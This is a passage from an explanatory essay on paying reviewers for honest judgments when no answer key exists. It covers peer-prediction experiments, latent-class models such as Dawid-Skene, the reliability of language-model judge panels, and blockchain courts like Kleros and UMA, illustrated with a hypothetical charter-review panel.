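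Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people converge on honesty in *Trick or Treat*. They recruited almost 2,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk for an online game about Halloween. In each round, the computer chose one of two houses at random. One gave out M&M's 20% of the time, the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received a candy from the chosen house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown could not check these claims, and set each player's payment by looking up the players' claims in a table. The players knew all the probabilities and had to pass a quiz on the rules.

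Groups of three or four strangers played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to her average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

The researchers tried four payment tables, all based on Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings's generalisation of Miller and colleagues' method. The first two compared each player with one other player, and the last two compared her with all three others. Comparing her with all three allows the organiser to make unanimous answers unstable or unprofitable. Under the last two tables, a player did best by agreeing with most, but not all, of the others.

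| Payment table | Reward if all give the same answer | Expected reward if all are honest | Games that ended in a constant pattern | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | $0.91 | About 46% on M&M's | 5% at most |
| 2 | $1.50 for either | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.80, and not stable | $0.90 | Under 5%, with three players giving one answer and the fourth the other | None |
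| 4 | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

To count these outcomes, the researchers had to infer strategies from claims, because a player who receives M&M's and says so may be honest or may say "M&M's" every time. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each player follows one of a few unseen strategies and has a fixed chance of switching after each round. A strategy consists of two numbers, the probability of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and after receiving gummy bears. The researchers did not specify the strategies in advance, but most of the ones the model estimated were close to honesty or to always giving the same answer. They then worked out each player's most likely sequence of strategies. A simpler count of which claims fitted which strategy gave almost the same results.

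Under the first table, a third of players claimed M&M's throughout and another third switched to doing so during the game. Players averaged $1.13 per round, compared with the $0.91 they could have expected from honesty. The second table paid the same for both constant answers, but many groups still coordinated, on gummy bears. These were slightly more common, at 55% of candies, and players said in the exit survey that they had deliberately used this fact.

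The results under the last two tables fit the focal-point argument less well. Both tables discouraged constant answers, but no group settled on honesty, even under the fourth table, where honesty paid over three times as much as unanimity. Under the third table, over half the players used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because the table was so complicated.

In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. Players in this game saw their candy without any effort, so they had no work to skip, whereas a reviewer paid a flat fee to read a long ruling might skip the reading. The solo players also had no group to coordinate with and saw nobody else's claims, so the flat fee may not explain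 the whole difference. The groups stayed together, which made it easier for players to learn to cooperate than if they had been randomly rematched. Members of a permanent legal panel could learn to cooperate in much the same way, though the association could make this harder by keeping reports secret.

### Experiments in which peer payments worked

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) uses a simpler rule. For the charter panel, the association would announce that it expects 22% of reports to be departures. A reviewer who reports a departure earns the actual share minus 22%, and one who reports "faithful" earns 22% minus the actual share. On a large, honest panel, a reviewer who has found a departure expects a share of 48% and a gain of 0.26, while one who has found nothing expects a share of 15% and a gain of 0.07. The average gain is 0.115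 points, the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, but the association needs only one ruling.

If everybody gives the same answer, the association cancels all the bets, so constant answers earn nothing. Baillon and colleagues prove that when the stakes are high enough to compensate for the effort, honest work is an equilibrium and pays better than the equilibria in which nobody makes an effort. They assume all participants start with the same expected share. The cancellation rule also applies only when answers are unanimous. If nine in ten reviewers always reported a departure and the rest stayed honest, the share reporting a departure would be about 92%, and each reviewer who always reported one would earn 0.70 points on every ruling.

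The participants in their experiment with boxes of marbles and unpaid chores didn't exploit this. Among the 210 students, paying for correct answers raised the share of chores completed by 23 percentage points over a flat fee, and peer betting raised it by 14 to 16 points. Under all three kinds of pay, those who drew a marble usually reported what it suggested, and groups did not swap the labels. But participants had little chance to learn to coordinate, because they made ten separate choices rather than watching the same few people for 20 rounds.

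In a second study, Baillon and colleagues asked students in the UK whether they had been in situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as sharing a lift. The announced share was the share who had admitted this the previous week. Compared with a flat fee, peer betting raised admissions by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Showing people the previous share without the bet had no significant effect. In the first week, the announced shares came from people on a flat fee, so anyone who expected the bets to increase admissions could have profited by making false ones. The second week's shares came from people who had placed bets, which makes this explanation less likely there. But nobody knows how many of the extra admissions were true. The effect also disappeared when the questions asked about doing something at least twice.

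Reciprocal scoring applies the same idea to forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into separate teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. They acknowledge that everyone could settle on a lazy answer. For example, three forecasters might have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero or copy a figure from a quick search. But if they know that one of them always estimates the number carefully, and that everyone who does so will reach the same figure, the others have to do the same to win.

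That argument is less reassuring for the charter. Two honest reviewers disagree on 23% of rulings, so careful work does not always lead to the same answer. The argument also relies on the all-or-nothing prize. When pay depends on the other team's median, one conscientious person in a team of twelve can hardly change what the rest should predict.

In the first of Karger and colleagues' two studies, 1,284 people forecast things like the weather, oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. One group competed for bonuses based on accuracy against real outcomes, and another for bonuses based on closeness to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. In a control group, bonuses were awarded at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used the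 full range of each forecast, the group scored against real outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against superforecasters.

However, the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, which tied their forecasts to the truth in a way that a closed panel's would not be. This was not a test of groups predicting each other, as Lehmann points out, but it does show that people will work to match a panel they believe to be accurate. The association could do the equivalent by scoring ordinary reviewers against a few experts whom it kept honest in some other way.

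Only the second study used two teams that predicted each other. In August 2020, about two dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect Covid deaths in the United States. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for that year were very similar (correlation 0.83). The scheme paid them for agreeing, though, and both teams could consult the same published models and news. Their median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they had sometimes reported something else.

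A forecaster with private information also has a reason to withhold it, because the other team may not have it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. A charter panel would rarely be that large, so one member's knowledge of the drafting history might well stay out of the reports.

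### Peer prediction or spot checks

The association might combine peer prediction with occasional checks by a trusted reviewer. It would score a randomly chosen portion of the reports against the reviewer's own and pay for the rest by peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare this design with a simpler one that checks reports in the same way but pays a flat fee for the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions, the design with peer prediction needs at least as many checks as the simpler one.

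The charter panel shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a point is worth 1,000 euros, reading costs 50 euros, and the trusted reviewer is as accurate as an honest panel member. The association uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula for the checks. In the combined design, it also uses the formula for the remaining rulings.

With a flat fee for unchecked rulings, a reviewer who judges by length earns nothing extra from a check, while one who reads earns an extra 115 euros on average. Reading is worth 50 euros if the chance of a check is at least 43%. What her colleagues do doesn't affect her pay, so honesty is her best strategy whatever she expects of them.

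When peer prediction is used to pay for unchecked rulings, a panel that judges by length earns 500 euros per reviewer on each one. An honest panel earns 115 euros per reviewer on every ruling, or 65 after the cost of reading. Honesty pays better only if the chance of a check is at least 87%, because the checks now have to outweigh the reward for coordinating.

Raising the pay per point reduces the checks needed much more in the simple design. At 5,000 euros a point, the simple design needs checks on only about 9% of rulings, while the combined design still needs 79%. The combined design never needs less than 77%, however much the association pays per point. For the same reason, Dasgupta and Ghosh's remedy of adding a very small number of trusted reviewers works against constant answers but not against a shared signal that takes little effort to observe.

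The theorem applies when reporting the low-effort signal is an equilibrium that pays everyone more than honesty, even if reading takes no effort and there are no checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that this condition holds for every scheme they knew of that needs no advance knowledge of the signals, provided that the low-effort signal takes no effort to get, is the same for all reviewers and is spread evenly over the possible answers, and that checks are scored as above. They also assume that each reviewer uses one strategy for all cases, and that the organiser wants to minimise checks and does not mind how much it pays out, which fits a teacher awarding marks better than an association with a budget.

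They also set a high standard for peer prediction by requiring honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium. An organiser who trusted reviewers to be honest even when another equilibrium paid more could use fewer checks, or none. The Halloween game gives little support for such trust, but its players did not have to work for their information.

The same three researchers report that a peer-grading system with this simple design worked well over three years in a large class, where teaching assistants could supply the trusted marks. The association would need someone whose reading of the charter its members accept as unbiased, and whose time it can afford for enough rulings to keep the panel reading.

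## Inferring the answer key from patterns of agreement

If the association counts votes to decide which rulings depart from the charter, a careless reviewer has as much say as a careful one, and the association doesn't know who is careful. Latent-truth models treat the correct answer to each case as unobserved and estimate it along with each reviewer's error rates, using only the record of who reported what.

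*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard model for patient records, which can contain errors even when nobody has the true answer to check them against. Dawid and Skene applied the model to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. Walter and Irwig mention this application in their review of such methods, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988).

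In the model, every case belongs to one true class, and each class has a fixed frequency. For the charter, the classes are "faithful" and "unfaithful". Each reviewer has an error table listing how often she gives each report for each true class. On the panel from earlier sections, a reviewer reports a departure in 70% of unfaithful rulings and 10% of faithful ones.

The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among rulings of the same true class, one reviewer's errors are unrelated to another's. The association can then multiply the reviewers' individual probabilities. Three reviewers all report a departure in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of unfaithful rulings, but in only 0.1% of faithful ones.

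### Estimating the answers and the error rates in turn

If the association knew the correct answers, it could count each reviewer's mistakes. If it knew the reviewers' error rates, it could use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that each ruling is unfaithful. It knows neither, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

Suppose three reviewers with the panel's error rates all judge the same 1,000 rulings. The table shows the reports they would produce on average and how the algorithm's estimates develop.

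| Reviewers reporting a departure | Rulings | Chance of a departure: starting guess | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 110 | 100% | 78% | 80% |
| 1 | 232 | 0% | 9% | 16% |
| None | 589 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The starting guess is the majority vote, which classifies 179 rulings as unfaithful. Each reviewer reported a departure in about 143 of these, so her estimated detection rate is 80%. She also reported departures in 77 of the other 821 rulings, so her estimated false alarm rate is 9%.

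The expectation step uses these rates to recalculate the chance that each ruling is unfaithful, which is now 78% for a ruling with two departure reports. The maximization step then re-estimates the error rates, counting that ruling as 0.78 of an unfaithful one and 0.22 of a faithful one. This gives a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 11%. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", settles after a few dozen rounds at 70% and 10%, with 20% of rulings unfaithful. These are the figures that generated the reports.

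The majority vote overstated how well the reviewers detected departures because each reviewer's own vote helped decide what counted as the truth. Walter and Irwig's data show the same effect. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Measured against the majority opinion, the radiologists missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The latent-truth model estimated that they missed 24%, 36% and 25%.

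Those estimates were also very uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men seemed to have the condition. The association would have the same trouble if departures were rare. It could estimate quite precisely how often a reviewer raises false alarms, but it would have few cases for estimating how often she misses a departure.

### Why three reviewers are enough

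In the simplest version of the problem, half of all rulings are unfaithful, and each reviewer is equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful ones. Suppose Fiona and Georg agree on 74% of rulings, Fiona and Hanna on 66%, and Georg and Hanna on 62%. Finding each reviewer's accuracy from these rates takes only a little algebra.

Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

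p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

It helps to replace each accuracy by the reviewer's edge over guessing, e = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for someone who is always right. Twice the agreement rate minus 1 then equals the product of the two edges. The three agreement rates therefore give

- Fiona × Georg = 0.48
- Fiona × Hanna = 0.32
- Georg × Hanna = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Fiona's edge: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8, so she is right 90% of the time. Georg's edge is then 0.6 and Hanna's is 0.4, so they are right 80% and 70% of the time.

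This would not work without Hanna, because an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it also fits one perfect reviewer and one who is right 74% of the time.

The association can also use the accuracies to decide how much weight to give each vote. If Fiona reports a departure and the other two report "faithful", a majority vote picks "faithful". But the two answers are almost equally likely, at 49% for a departure and 51% for "faithful", because Fiona's report counts for nearly as much as the other two together.

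If the frequency of departures is unknown and reviewers may miss them more often than they raise false alarms, there is more to estimate. Walter and Irwig count a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each reviewer, plus the frequency of departures, so there are five unknowns with two reviewers and seven with three. Yes-or-no reports from two reviewers give only three independent frequencies, while reports from three give seven, exactly enough. With four reviewers, there are nine unknowns and fifteen frequencies, which leaves six to test whether the model fits.

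Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, solve the three-reviewer case directly, so that no algorithm is needed. On the original panel, the chance that two reviewers both report a departure is 0.0576 higher than if their reports were unrelated, and the square root of this gap is 0.24. With q for the share of unfaithful rulings and 22% for how often each reviewer reports a departure, the formulas become

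- detection rate = 0.22 + 0.24 × √((1 − q)/q) = 0.70
- false alarm rate = 0.22 − 0.24 × √(q/(1 − q)) = 0.10.

The value of q, 20%, comes from comparing the rate at which all three reports agree to the rate at which pairs agree. Pepe and Janes admit that they have no intuitive explanation for this part, but the formulas for a reviewer's rates are easier to interpret. A reviewer who guessed at random would report a departure equally often in both kinds of ruling, and the formulas start with both of her rates at that 22%. The more she agrees with her colleagues beyond chance, the further her estimated rates move from 22% toward greater accuracy. Any unexplained agreement therefore raises the reviewers' estimated accuracy.

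### The mirror image

The square of Fiona's edge is 0.64, so her edge could also be −0.8. Georg's would then be −0.6 and Hanna's −0.4, and the three would be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They would still agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of rulings. Every combination of reports would be exactly as frequent as before, so collecting more reports would not help distinguish the two cases.

The algorithm sorts rulings into two groups, but nothing in the reports identifies which group is the unfaithful one, a problem statisticians call label switching. The analyst has to add an assumption, usually that judges are better than chance. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024), for example, requires every test to detect a condition at least as often as it raises a false alarm. Starting the EM algorithm from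 the majority vote usually has the same effect but leaves the assumption unstated.

The assumption need not hold for every reviewer. If only Hanna were worse than chance, she would agree with each of the others on fewer than half of the rulings, and the association would notice. But it cannot detect a panel that is mostly wrong.

This is a minor concern for radiologists but a bigger one for the charter. Suppose nine of ten reviewers have learned the same mistaken reading of a clause, and the tenth reads it correctly. On rulings about that clause, the model will score the nine as accurate and the tenth as worse than chance. If the association paid reviewers by estimated accuracy, it would pay the tenth the least.

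### What the hidden variable stands for

A latent-truth model can go wrong even when every reviewer is better than chance. Suppose Fiona, Georg and Hanna judge the rulings by a doctrine they all learned in the same course, rather than by the charter, and the doctrine gives the right result in 60% of cases. Fiona applies it correctly 90% of the time, Georg 80% and Hanna 70%, and their errors in applying it are independent of one another and of whether the doctrine is right.

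Their agreement rates are again 74%, 66% and 62%, so the model again produces accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But Fiona is right only when she applies the doctrine correctly and it is right, or when she slips and it is wrong:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

By the same calculation, Georg is right 56% of the time and Hanna 54%. When all three report a departure, the model's estimate of the chance that there is one is 98.8%, but the real chance is 59.8%. Adding reviewers who took the same course would push the model's estimate towards 100%, while the real chance would stay near 60%.

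No statistical test on the reports could reveal the problem, because the model fits perfectly. The reviewers' errors are independent given the doctrine's answer. That answer is the hidden variable that explains the reviewers' agreement, and the association has labelled it "the truth".

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, use similar mathematics but are open about what the hidden variable represents. They wrote for anthropologists, who interview people about their culture without knowing the right answers beforehand. Their cultural consensus theory assumes that all informants share one answer key, that they answer independently, and that each informant is equally competent on every question. An informant's competence is the probability that she knows the answer; if she doesn't know it, she guesses. On yes-or-no questions, an informant with a competence of 0.8 knows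 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so she is right 90% of the time. Competence is the same quantity as Fiona's edge.

Their example of suitable data comes from James Boster's study of how the Aguaruna people classify manioc. He walked informants through gardens and asked them what kind of manioc each plant was. Informants who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he repeated the test, and women knew more than men. The theory works well for this kind of question because the correct name of a plant is whatever the community calls it.

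The anthropologist can also use the correlations between informants' answers to check whether the model applies. If people share a body of knowledge, their answers should correlate positively, apart from sampling noise. If some informants' answers correlate negatively, Romney and colleagues conclude that the model does not apply, perhaps because the informants don't share a culture.

This could help the association recognise the two schools of interpretation that defeated the surprisingly popular rule. On rulings where the schools reach opposite results, members of different schools will agree less than half the time. Romney and colleagues' approach would then indicate that there is no common answer key. The Dawid-Skene model allows for reviewers who do worse than chance, so it would instead treat the larger school's answers as correct and the smaller school's members as reliably wrong. If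 the association had recruited from only one school, neither method would show a problem.

### Warnings from medical testing

Doctors often have to evaluate a new test for a disease when no reference standard can reliably show who has it. Latent-truth models look ideal for this, and medical researchers have used them widely under the name latent class analysis. Occasionally a reference standard does exist, so researchers can fit the models without it and then check the results against it.

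Pepe and Janes examined three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true condition was known. They fitted the model to the test results alone and then compared its estimates with the truth.

| Hearing test | Impairments detected: estimated | Actual | False alarms: estimated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| 2 | 76% | 63% | 13% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |

The model greatly overestimated the accuracy of every test. When all three tests were positive, it estimated a 99% chance of impairment, but only 63% of those people were impaired. When all three were negative, it estimated a chance below 1%, but 23% were impaired.

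The tests tended to fail on the same people. All three wrongly flagged 76 of the 389 subjects without an impairment, whereas independent errors would have produced about 30 such cases. They also all missed 38 of the 277 impaired subjects, compared with an expected 9. In the model, this extra agreement could only count as accuracy. Pepe and Janes note that such dependence is common, for instance because every test detects severe cases of a disease more easily. Rulings also vary in difficulty, so the whole panel could miss a subtle departure.

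With three judges, nobody can check the independence assumption from the data. Suppose Fiona and Georg consult the same commentary, and that Fiona is 70% accurate, Georg 65% and Hanna 90%. Suppose also that, because of the commentary, Fiona and Georg are both right on 54.5% of rulings and both wrong on 19.5%. Fiona and Georg then agree on 74% of rulings, Fiona and Hanna on 66%, and Georg and Hanna on 62%. Every combination of reports is exactly as frequent as under the original explanation, but Hanna is now the best reviewer.

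The two explanations also lead to opposite decisions. If Fiona and Georg report a departure and Hanna reports "faithful", the chance of a departure is 94% if all three work independently, and 24% if Fiona and Georg share a commentary.

More judges make independence testable in principle, but the checks are weak. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias estimates of error rates and disease prevalence. With few diagnostic tests, measures of fit may not distinguish the right model from the wrong one. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of evaluating tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, summarises later work as showing that this difficulty typically persists with up to ten tests.

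Okkaoglu and colleagues measured how often standard checks find the problem. They simulated four medical tests and made tests 1 and 2 tend to succeed or fail together on diseased patients. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of accuracy, sample size and other conditions. Then they fitted a model that assumed independence and applied three common checks of whether any pair of tests agreed more or less than the model predicted.

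The checks identified the dependent pair only 10% to 12% of the time. They wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 50% to 65% of cases, probably because the model had already counted the agreement between tests 1 and 2 as accuracy, so the leftover discrepancies showed up elsewhere. Checks of the overall fit did better, signalling a problem in 65% to 74% of cases. An association that used these checks might learn that something was wrong with its panel, but it could easily blame the wrong reviewers.

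### Panels of language models

Developers now often use language models to judge other models' output, and combine several judges in the hope that their errors cancel out. The association might do the same with AI reviewers, which could read every ruling cheaply. But language models learn from overlapping text, have similar designs and often receive the same instructions, which is good reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

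Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested panels of 5 to 17 language models on five benchmarks with known answers. The majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the majority vote of 17 models was wrong 23% of the time. Equally skilled models with independent errors would produce that error rate if each were right only about 59% of the time. It seems more likely that many of the models' errors coincided.

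Agreement was also a poor guide to which verdicts to trust. Ba and colleagues ranked the items by a Dawid-Skene model's uncertainty. In the least uncertain half, the majority was still wrong on 9% of items for MMLU, 22% for Chatbot Arena, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, and 27% for LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions.

Their own method does somewhat better by using evidence beyond the votes. It compares each judge's confidence with what the rest of the panel would predict and, where possible, repeats the judging with the answers swapped or the instructions changed. A panel whose verdict changes with the order of the answers was probably not responding to their content. In the half of the items that the method rated safest, the errors fell to 6%, 20% and 24%. The method would still miss a mistake that all the judges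 make confidently under every wording, and Ba and colleagues describe their hidden variable as the panel's underlying consensus without claiming that it is correct.

Another approach is to model the dependence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from the physics of magnets. Each judge has a leaning towards one answer, and each pair of judges has a coupling that makes them more or less likely to vote together. In the most flexible version, the couplings can depend on the true answer. The method gives less weight to agreement between judges who usually agree.

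The experiments used six language models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate. A weighted vote that assumed independence was right on 82%, 72% and 61% of items. The most flexible version of the new model reached 90%, 79% and 68%. An improvement of 7 or 8 percentage points from the same votes is strong evidence that the judges' errors were not independent. On the toxicity task, however, the "true" answer was whatever at least half of the human annotators had said, so accuracy there measured agreement with another majority vote.

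Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges doesn't always solve the problem. In their example, every judge is better than chance, but on one kind of item the judges tend to vote together, usually for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. A method that assumes independence treats their agreement on a wrong answer as overwhelming evidence for it, and keeps making these errors however many judges there are. With enough judges, a method that models this correlation can avoid nearly all of these errors, because a lopsided vote in either direction identifies that kind of item. The association would have to be very sure of its model before it rejected a ruling on the grounds that almost every reviewer had called it faithful.

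More data can also make a wrong model's results look more reliable. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated judges of varying skill comparing pairs of language models. They ranked the models with a standard method that treats all judges as equally reliable. As comparisons accumulated, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less and less often, because they shrank around biased estimates. Estimating each judge's sensitivity to quality fixed this in the simulations. But Xu and colleagues stress that this sensitivity is relative to the ranking the method has learned and doesn't measure objective correctness.

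### Small sets of cases

A charter panel would more likely have too few reports than too many. On a five-point scale, a Dawid-Skene error table has 25 cells for each judge, and a few dozen cases are too few to estimate them reliably. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, replaces the table with five numbers per judge. One describes how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality, and the other four mark where the judge moves from one rating to the next.

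Ahn tested the method with five language models on news summaries (SummEval), replies in conversations (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings, on the full set and on random samples of 50 items.

| Method | Summaries: all 1,600 | 50 | Replies: all 360 | 50 | Translations: all 19,725 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
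| Simple average | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

On the full sets, Dawid-Skene clearly beat the simple average for summaries and replies, but most of its advantage disappeared with 50 items. Across 30 other randomly chosen panels, also with 50 items, it did worse than the simple average on all three tasks, while AGORA matched or slightly beat the average. AGORA's gains over the average were largest when some judges agreed with the rest of the panel much more than others did. The association could check for this difference in agreement without knowing any correct answers.

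These differences are small, and a panel of similarly skilled reviewers with 50 rulings would lose little by averaging. Yes-or-no reports require fewer estimates than a five-point scale, so Dawid-Skene might do better with them. Ahn's method still assumes that judges' errors are independent given an item's quality, so it doesn't correct errors that judges share because they follow the same doctrine.

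### What a few known answers add

The most promising remedy is to find out the truth about some cases. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, which summarises a follow-up by Albert and Dodd, reports that knowing the answer for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

A few expert answers can distinguish between the two explanations for Fiona, Georg and Hanna's reports, even though a million more reports could not. Fiona and Georg agree against Hanna on 23% of rulings. The pair is right in 94% of those disputes if all three work independently, but in only 24% if Fiona and Georg share a commentary. If the association asks an expert to settle ten of the disputes, Fiona and Georg should be right in about nine under the first explanation and two or three under the second.

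Known answers also remove the mirror-image problem. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, notes that a judge who is right 30% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time if somebody knows which is which, because the association can reverse the first judge's verdicts. Li tested this on four benchmarks with between 38 and 174 automated judges. After Li used known answers to adjust the combined probabilities, keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. On one benchmark, RewardBench 2, the average penalty for misplaced confidence (the log loss) was 0.006 with all judges and 0.013 with the top five.

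Both figures are very low, corresponding to average probabilities of about 99% on the correct answer. But Li used half of each benchmark for calibration, between 175 and about 1,490 known answers, which is more than a charter panel could realistically get.

The association could instead mix a few anchor cases, whose answers it has established by other means, into the reviewers' ordinary work. If it used 20 anchors chosen at random from all rulings, Fiona would get about 12 right under the shared doctrine. The model's estimate of 90% implies 18, so the association would easily notice the discrepancy. But it may not be able to choose anchors at random, because experts agree most easily on the easy rulings. If those are the ones the doctrine gets right, Fiona will score 18 out of 20, and the anchors will appear to confirm the false estimate.

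## Courts and oracles that pay voters for joining the majority

Two online systems pay people to decide what a text requires when there is no known correct answer. Kleros is a court whose jurors settle disputes such as whether a freelancer's website meets the terms of a contract. UMA is a protocol whose token holders decide how to pay out disputed bets on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. Both run on blockchains, public ledgers on which programs can hold money and release it automatically. These programs cannot look up events in the outside world, so they need a source of answers, called an oracle. Both systems use a vote as their oracle, and voters gain money if they side with the majority and lose money if they vote against it.

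### From stake to appeal

Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, describe the court they helped to design. Anyone can become a juror by depositing, or staking, a token called PNK in a court that suits their skills. The system draws jurors at random, with one entry per staked token. Someone with many tokens can win several seats on the same jury, with a vote for each. The system allots votes by token because it cannot detect whether ten accounts belong to ten people or to one.

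The parties submit evidence, and the jurors read it along with the court's policies, which resemble a judge's instructions to a jury. Each juror then submits an encrypted fingerprint of her vote, which hides the vote but commits her to it. After voting closes, she reveals the vote, and the software checks that it matches the fingerprint.

Jurors who chose the winning outcome share the fees and the deposits of those who did not. Anyone who fails to reveal a vote loses at least as much as a juror on the losing side. A dissatisfied party can appeal to a jury of twice the previous size plus one, so a jury of 3 grows to 7, then 15. Fees rise with the number of jurors. After enough appeals, a case moves to a more general court with a larger pool of jurors. The result of the last round determines the payments for every round.

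This last rule greatly affects what a juror should report. Suppose three reviewers from the charter panel judge a ruling, each with a fee of 55 euros and a deposit of 440 euros, and one of them finds a departure. If there is no appeal and her colleagues are honest, she expects to lose about 37 euros by reporting it and 19 by hiding it. If the case is certain to go to an appeal that always reaches the correct answer, she expects to lose 2 euros by reporting it and 240 by hiding it.

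With such an appeal, a reviewer also earns more by reading than by not reading. One who puts in 50 euros' worth of work earns about 2 euros per case after that cost, while one who always says "faithful" loses about 40 cents. Lesaege and colleagues derive the general conditions for setting fees and deposits in this way. The deposit must be large here, about eight times the fee, because "faithful" is right so often. But this result depends on what jurors expect the appeal to decide, and appeal jurors are also paid for matching a result.

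Under UMA's procedure, someone proposes an outcome after an event and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody posts an equal bond to challenge the proposal within a set period, the bet pays out. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged. After a second challenge, holders of the UMA token vote in secret, with voting power proportional to the tokens they have staked. An outcome needs 65% of the vote, and holders who vote for another outcome or don't vote lose part of their stake. The result can't be appealed to a different body.

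Truthcoin, a design from 2014, included a vote with penalties of this kind, according to *SoK*, a survey of decentralised prediction markets by Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025). Truthcoin used the vote to settle every bet, whereas Polymarket uses such a vote only for disputed bets.

### Why this is not peer prediction proper

Both systems are forms of output agreement with deposits at stake. Neither asks voters for forecasts, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or deducts points for agreement across unrelated cases, as the multi-task mechanisms do. The vote both decides the case and provides the standard for judging the voters, whereas an association that used peer prediction could pay its reviewers by one formula and reach its verdict by another.

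Kleros does give some extra reward for being right when others are wrong. If only one of the three first-round jurors agrees with the final result, she takes all the fees and lost deposits, or 1,045 euros in the example above. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. It helps a dissenter only if she expects a later jury to agree with her.

In *Decentralized justice* (2023), Ast, George and colleagues from the Kleros team explain that Kleros cannot simply adopt peer prediction methods, because many of them work only if participants do not collude, and a juror with several votes can collude with herself. Under a multi-task mechanism, for example, someone who held two seats on every jury could enter the same random answers in both and collect a reward because the answers match perfectly.

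An attacker can also bribe jurors by promising that if they vote for a false outcome and it loses, he will cover their losses and add a little extra. Each juror then does best to accept, whatever the others do. If they all accept, the false outcome wins and the attacker pays nothing. Ast and colleagues note that this attack needs a much larger budget when winners share the losers' deposits, as in Kleros, than when every winner gets a fixed reward.

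### Is the truth a focal point?

Designers defend these systems with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applied the idea to facts in a proposal called SchellingCoin. Coin holders would vote on a question such as whether it rained in Paris that morning. Those in the majority would gain 10% more coins, and the rest would lose 10% of theirs. Each holder would vote for the truth because she expected the others to do so for the same reason.

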